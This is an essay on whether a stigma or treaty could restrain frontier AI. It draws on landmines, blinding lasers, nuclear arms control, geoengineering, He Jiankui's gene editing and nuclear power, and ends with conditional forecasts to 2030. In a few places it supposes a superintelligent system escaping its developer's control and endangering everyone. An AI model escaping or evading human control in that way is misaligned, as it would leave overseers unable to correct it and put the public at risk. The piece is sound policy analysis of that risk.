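The draft treaty cites the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent for stopping a technology in advance. But that ban let armies keep all their other lasers, while a ban on superintelligence would prohibit what several of the world's richest companies are openly trying to build.

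Neither campaign has had evidence like the photographs of amputees that the campaign against landmines used. Frontier AI does have some victims, including teenagers whose families have sued chatbot makers over their suicides. But those deaths are an argument for safer chatbots, and a company can respond by adding parental controls while it trains a more powerful model. Campaigners most fear a system that nobody can control, and no such system has harmed anyone yet.

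### Few builders, large buildings and shared danger

Many groups could build something like the Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, but only a handful of companies can train the most capable AI models. So campaigners can name those companies, picket their offices and write to most of their senior researchers.

But most of these companies are in two rival countries. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. If a stigma stopped only American developers, Chinese ones might reach the same point within a year, or later if they depend on copying American work. *The Tragedy of Productivity* also argues that barriers to entry are falling, since training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and better algorithms keep lowering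 the price of a given ability. There may still be few producers at the frontier, because the leaders spend more each year to stay ahead, but more producers will be able to build what was dangerous two years ago.

Timing favors a campaign against superintelligence more than it favored the campaign against killer robots. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent innovation more easily than proliferation. Innovation needs capital, educated people, the rule of law and the prospect of profit, and few countries have them all. Once a technology exists, other countries can copy it. The campaign against killer robots faced proliferation from the start, because armies had been buying the Harpy for years before it began. Nobody has yet built superintelligence, so a stigma would only need to reach the few places that could build it first.

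Large training runs are also easier to detect than a change in a drone's software. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that satellites can spot the construction of data centres, chip factories and power supplies, and that infrared images can show which data centres are running. But satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data centre is used for AI.

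Inspectors would have to verify on site that developers were complying with an agreement on frontier AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes combining inspections with suppliers' records, cameras and checks of a facility's design, like those the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out. In data centres, design checks could help rule out hidden rooms full of undeclared chips. The scheme would fail if developers could train dangerous models across thousands of ordinary consumer devices.

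*The Tragedy of Productivity* calls AI development "fundamentally unverifiable" because anyone can copy a finished model instantly and developers can train in secret. The point about copying is right, but the one about secrecy seems too strong as long as frontier training needs enormous numbers of specialised chips, though it may become right later. Whether secret training can be detected matters because even a weak stigma can help when each side has a fair chance of catching the other, as the example of two rival states showed.

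Another difference is that frontier AI may harm its builder. Soldiers in the First World War had reason to dislike gas even when their own side released it, because the wind could blow it back. If a superintelligent system escaped its developer's control, it would endanger the developer's country at least as much as a rival country. In the two-state example, this risk would reduce the reward for being the only one to build, so a smaller stigma could be enough to deter a state from building.

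That only works on people who believe in the danger. An official who thinks the risk is tiny, or that his own country's engineers can manage it, will see frontier AI much as generals see an autonomous drone. A person who believes in the danger has a reason to stop that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of him. He needs an assurance that others will stop too, which is what the employees who signed the July 2026 letter were asking for. Shared fear may therefore produce an agreement without much stigma, as it did between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War.

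Companies are also more vulnerable to public disapproval than armies, but campaigners may not keep this advantage. If governments took over the largest AI projects for security reasons, campaigners would again face officials who can classify the work and ignore protests.

### Lessons from the control of nuclear weapons

In 2019 Maas drew three lessons for military AI from the history of nuclear weapons. First, norms can slow the spread of a weapon once institutions support them. Second, organised groups of experts, or "epistemic communities", can bring about arms control. Third, complex systems produce failures even when nobody does anything unusual, which the sociologist Charles Perrow called "normal accidents". Maas thinks many military uses of AI will remain prone to these accidents, so promises of meaningful human control are largely inadequate.

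The lesson about accidents carries over best. Developers of frontier models also promise human oversight, which did not prevent the breach of Hugging Face. The lesson about experts is harder to apply because the people who understand frontier models best tend to work for the companies that build them. The Cold War strategists who argued for arms control mostly advised governments and did not own shares in missile manufacturers.

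Alarm about a technology can lead an expert to restrain it or to advance it, and Leó Szilárd, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, did both. He tried to get his colleagues to keep their fission results secret, though *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports Katja Grace's judgment that his success was limited or ambiguous at best. He also helped write the 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that urged President Roosevelt to support research on chain reactions, because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Many people at Anthropic give the same kind of reason for working there.

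Some scholars doubt that nuclear history is of much use. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) describes a split between those who find the comparison helpful and those who think it distracts from what is new about AI. Maas's later work moves somewhat away from the comparison. According to *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* (Rayón-Viña, 2026), his 2025 book argues that regulation fails when it focuses on an artefact and overlooks the social changes the artefact makes possible. Maas also expects AI governance to consist of many overlapping institutions, and would rather coordinate them than wait for one large one.

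If Maas is right, campaigners who want to stigmatize frontier AI face a trade-off between a target that is easy to condemn and one that is accurate. Landmines were easy to condemn because they were objects. A more accurate target for AI, such as replacing human researchers with AI systems that nobody supervises, is a practice, and it is harder to explain. But people do condemn practices they can picture. For example, they condemn drunk driving without condemning cars.

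Rayón-Viña objects that Maas says little about why those who benefit from secrecy or speed would accept limits. The weapons record supports that objection, since the powers that benefited most from autonomous weapons refused binding limits. Maas might reply that the conditions for governing a technology have often changed abruptly, so today's political obstacles are a poor guide to what will be possible in ten years. That is a good reason not to be confidently pessimistic, but campaigners can't use it to predict when conditions will change.

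Failure on weapons may also make success on frontier AI less likely. Lamberth and Scharre point out that arms control tends to build on earlier agreements. Ancient prohibitions on poison helped produce the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons, and the landmine treaty probably made the cluster munitions treaty possible. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have given negotiators some experience with defining and inspecting AI, which they so far lack.

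### Technologies that people held back

People sometimes give up valuable technologies, though we tend to notice only the ones that came into use. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though he says many need much more analysis. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), his essay based on this work, notes that governments considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also abandoned radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed.

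The essay does not claim this will happen with AI. Past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to pay off and had no profitable uses along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Maas thought these features were weaker or absent in AI. Public dislike of AI has grown since he wrote, but the profits from it have grown much faster.

The research group AI Impacts looks for cases closer to the question of stigma. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases where someone could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm to others. It has investigated three: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere) and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued*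 estimates that forgoing geoengineering alone gives up $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year in value by the middle of this century.

According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, social norms were a major reason these technologies were not pursued, especially where regulators could enforce the norms. A drug company that broke the rules by infecting volunteers with Covid would have lost its standing in medicine and perhaps its business. Regulators also had more reason to block than to approve, because the public blames them when they approve something harmful but hardly notices when they block something good.

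However, AI Impacts gives a strong reason for doubt. Much of the value in these cases would have gone to the public as cleaner air or fewer deaths, and no company could have charged for all of it. A technology is easier to pass up when someone else would have received most of the reward. Companies can charge for frontier AI, as Anthropic's share price shows.

Geoengineering also shows how a stigma among scientists can weaken. Climate scientists avoided the subject for decades, until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. Within two years, the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. In a small research community, everyone knows everyone else, so the group can maintain a taboo, but one prestigious member can also end it. AI Impacts doubts that stigma among scientists would work for AI at all, since so many people have already built careers in the field.

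### Scientists who condemned one of their own

Biologists have come closest to what Geoffrey Miller wanted from AI researchers. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genomes of twin girls as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. He seems to have expected acclaim. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment almost immediately, and so did leading geneticists abroad. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison. A Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, announced similar plans in 2019 but is not known to have carried them out.

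The condemnation was possible because scientists had already agreed on a norm. An international summit in 2015 had declared it irresponsible to use heritable editing in patients until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" about the use. So a conditional objection can disgrace someone who ignores its conditions. This is encouraging for campaigners against frontier AI, whose supporters mostly want to wait for proof of safety. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence, quoted in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), sets almost the same two conditions as the summit did.

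But the biologists gave up very little. Parents can avoid most inherited diseases by screening embryos, no army wanted edited children, and no large company had built its business on them. He Jiankui was also an outlier who had broken his profession's rules largely in secret. In AI, the people trying to build the most powerful systems lead the profession and announce their progress in press releases. Researchers can't ostracise them without ostracising their employers and many of their friends.

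The stigma on heritable editing may be fading. In 2025 an American company called Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. Several scientists had known of He Jiankui's plans before 2018 and did not make them public, which suggests that even a strong professional norm depends on someone willing to report a colleague.

For frontier AI, the closest equivalent to He's experiment would be a developer secretly breaking a rule its competitors had accepted. Hardly any such rule exists today, because the leading developers have not agreed on anything that a responsible developer must never do.

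### How nuclear power lost its standing

Nuclear power is a better match in scale, because it was a prestigious civilian technology with strong government support. Many countries then restricted it. Italians voted against it in referendums in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and 2011, after Fukushima. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. AI Impacts estimates that safety rules in the United States raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold. It also estimates that restrictions on nuclear power have cost a total of $1 billion to $10 billion a year and caused 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, mainly because countries burned more coal.

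Opposition to nuclear power often began locally. AI Impacts dates the start of American resistance to 1964, when a utility cancelled a planned reactor at Bodega Bay in California, and describes how local opposition grew into national movements. The current disputes over data centres could develop in a similar way. People can object to a reactor or data centre near their homes without having a view on energy policy or superintelligence.

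Restricting the construction of nuclear plants also slowed their improvement. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity had lowered the cost of a plant by a roughly constant fraction. When companies built fewer plants, they learned less about building them cheaply and safely, so nuclear power stayed expensive and became easier to reject. Disapproval might slow AI's improvement in the same way if it kept AI out of schools, hospitals and offices. But developers can test and improve models inside their own companies, and increasingly use them to do research, so limits on deployment may do less to slow the dangerous part of AI development.

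The stigma against nuclear power never became global. France built dozens of reactors while its neighbours were giving them up, and China is still building them. Where the norm held, it worked mainly through licences and safety rules that a country could enforce on its own territory. Countries that gave up nuclear power paid more for electricity but did not become militarily weaker, as they might if they gave up frontier AI.

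The stigma against nuclear power has also proved reversible. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy the output of a reopened reactor at Three Mile Island, the site of the worst American nuclear accident, to help power its data centres. The stigma may have been a mistake in the first place. AI Impacts considers public support for America's nuclear safety rules gravely misguided. Stigmatizing frontier AI might also delay useful medicines or cheaper services, and the public may be no better at telling a dangerous model from a useful one than it was at telling Chernobyl's reactor from safer designs.

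Even a repeat of this success might not be enough. With nuclear power, most risks grew with the number of plants, so stopping half the plants roughly halved the danger. AI Impacts points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. In that case, countries that refused to build one would protect nobody if others carried on.

### One campaign is a single case

The campaign against killer robots is limited evidence about frontier AI, because it concerned one technology and took place while relations between the main powers were getting worse. In a friendlier decade, the same campaign might have won at least a modest protocol. Lamberth and Scharre list several technologies that states regulated before relying on them, including blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space and on the seabed. In a broader survey of attempts at arms control since antiquity, the Center for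 a New American Security (CNAS, 2022) concludes that steps taken now could make control of military AI more likely.

The more serious objection is that the weapons campaign may simply be early, and so may the campaign against frontier AI. Campaigners wanted to stigmatize autonomous weapons before the weapons had done much harm, but many stigmas have formed only after the harm. The use of gas became widely repellent only after soldiers had experienced it on a large scale, despite the earlier declaration at The Hague. Americans considered smoking glamorous for decades before medical evidence and restrictions on where people could smoke made it disreputable.

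An AI disaster would probably change opinion faster than any campaign could, but it would not necessarily create the stigma that campaigners want. After Chernobyl, many people concluded that nuclear power should end, rather than that reactors needed better designs. After an AI disaster, people could instead conclude that AI needed to be improved. Its developers could blame a particular model or a careless customer, and officials could argue that the country needed better AI to defend itself. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face was a mild test of this, and the employees blamed nobody in particular in the letter that followed.

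Wide deployment can also work against stigma. Automatic air-defence guns became normal through decades of use, and hundreds of millions of people already use AI models. If campaigners wait for familiarity to turn people against frontier AI, they may find that people have grown used to it instead. And if the first true disaster were as bad as Jacob Coxon and others fear, nobody would be able to learn from it.

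### Predictions

The following predictions apply only if their conditions come about by the end of 2030. The percentages are rough judgments.

1. If the UN General Assembly votes on a resolution calling for binding limits on frontier AI, at least 120 states will vote for it, but the United States, China or both will not (80%). Most governments have no leading developer to protect, so a yes vote costs them as little as it did on autonomous weapons. The prediction fails if both powers vote yes or if fewer than 120 states do.

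2. If the United States and China agree on any limit on frontier development, their first joint text will be voluntary (90%). Neither would want to bind itself before it could check on the other. A voluntary text could still matter, because Lamberth and Scharre find that reciprocity makes states comply more than legal form does. A binding treaty with no voluntary agreement before it would refute the prediction.

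3. If formal negotiations on such limits begin, the participants will not agree within two years on which systems the limits cover (70%). Abilities are harder to define than weapons, and a government that dislikes the limits can hide behind the difficulty. Confidence is lower here because two powers that were both frightened could settle on a number quickly. An agreed definition within two years would show that the delay in Geneva had more to do with unwillingness than with the subject.

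4. If a government threatens to stop buying from the leading developers unless they drop a published safety limit, most of them will weaken or remove it within two years (75%). Each would expect a competitor to take the work. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of 48 wars in which James Morrow found that "unilateral restraint is rare", and companies under pressure have behaved similarly. The prediction fails if most of the developers keep the limit, which would be most likely if they refused together.

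5. If official investigators blame an AI system for an accident or attack that kills at least a hundred people, at least one large economy will suspend or ban a category of AI systems within two years, while either the United States or China continues frontier development (65%). Countries reacted just as unevenly to Chernobyl and Fukushima. The prediction would be wrong if no large economy imposed such a ban, or if both the United States and China stopped.

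6. If researchers come to regard any part of frontier AI work as disgraceful, they will condemn a particular practice, such as hiding a dangerous incident or letting AI systems design their successors unsupervised, before they condemn frontier development as a whole (80%). Developers can give up a practice and keep their jobs, and biologists likewise condemned heritable editing without condemning genetics. A survey could refute this if most AI researchers strongly opposed working for any frontier developer, but did not agree on any particular practice that was unacceptable.
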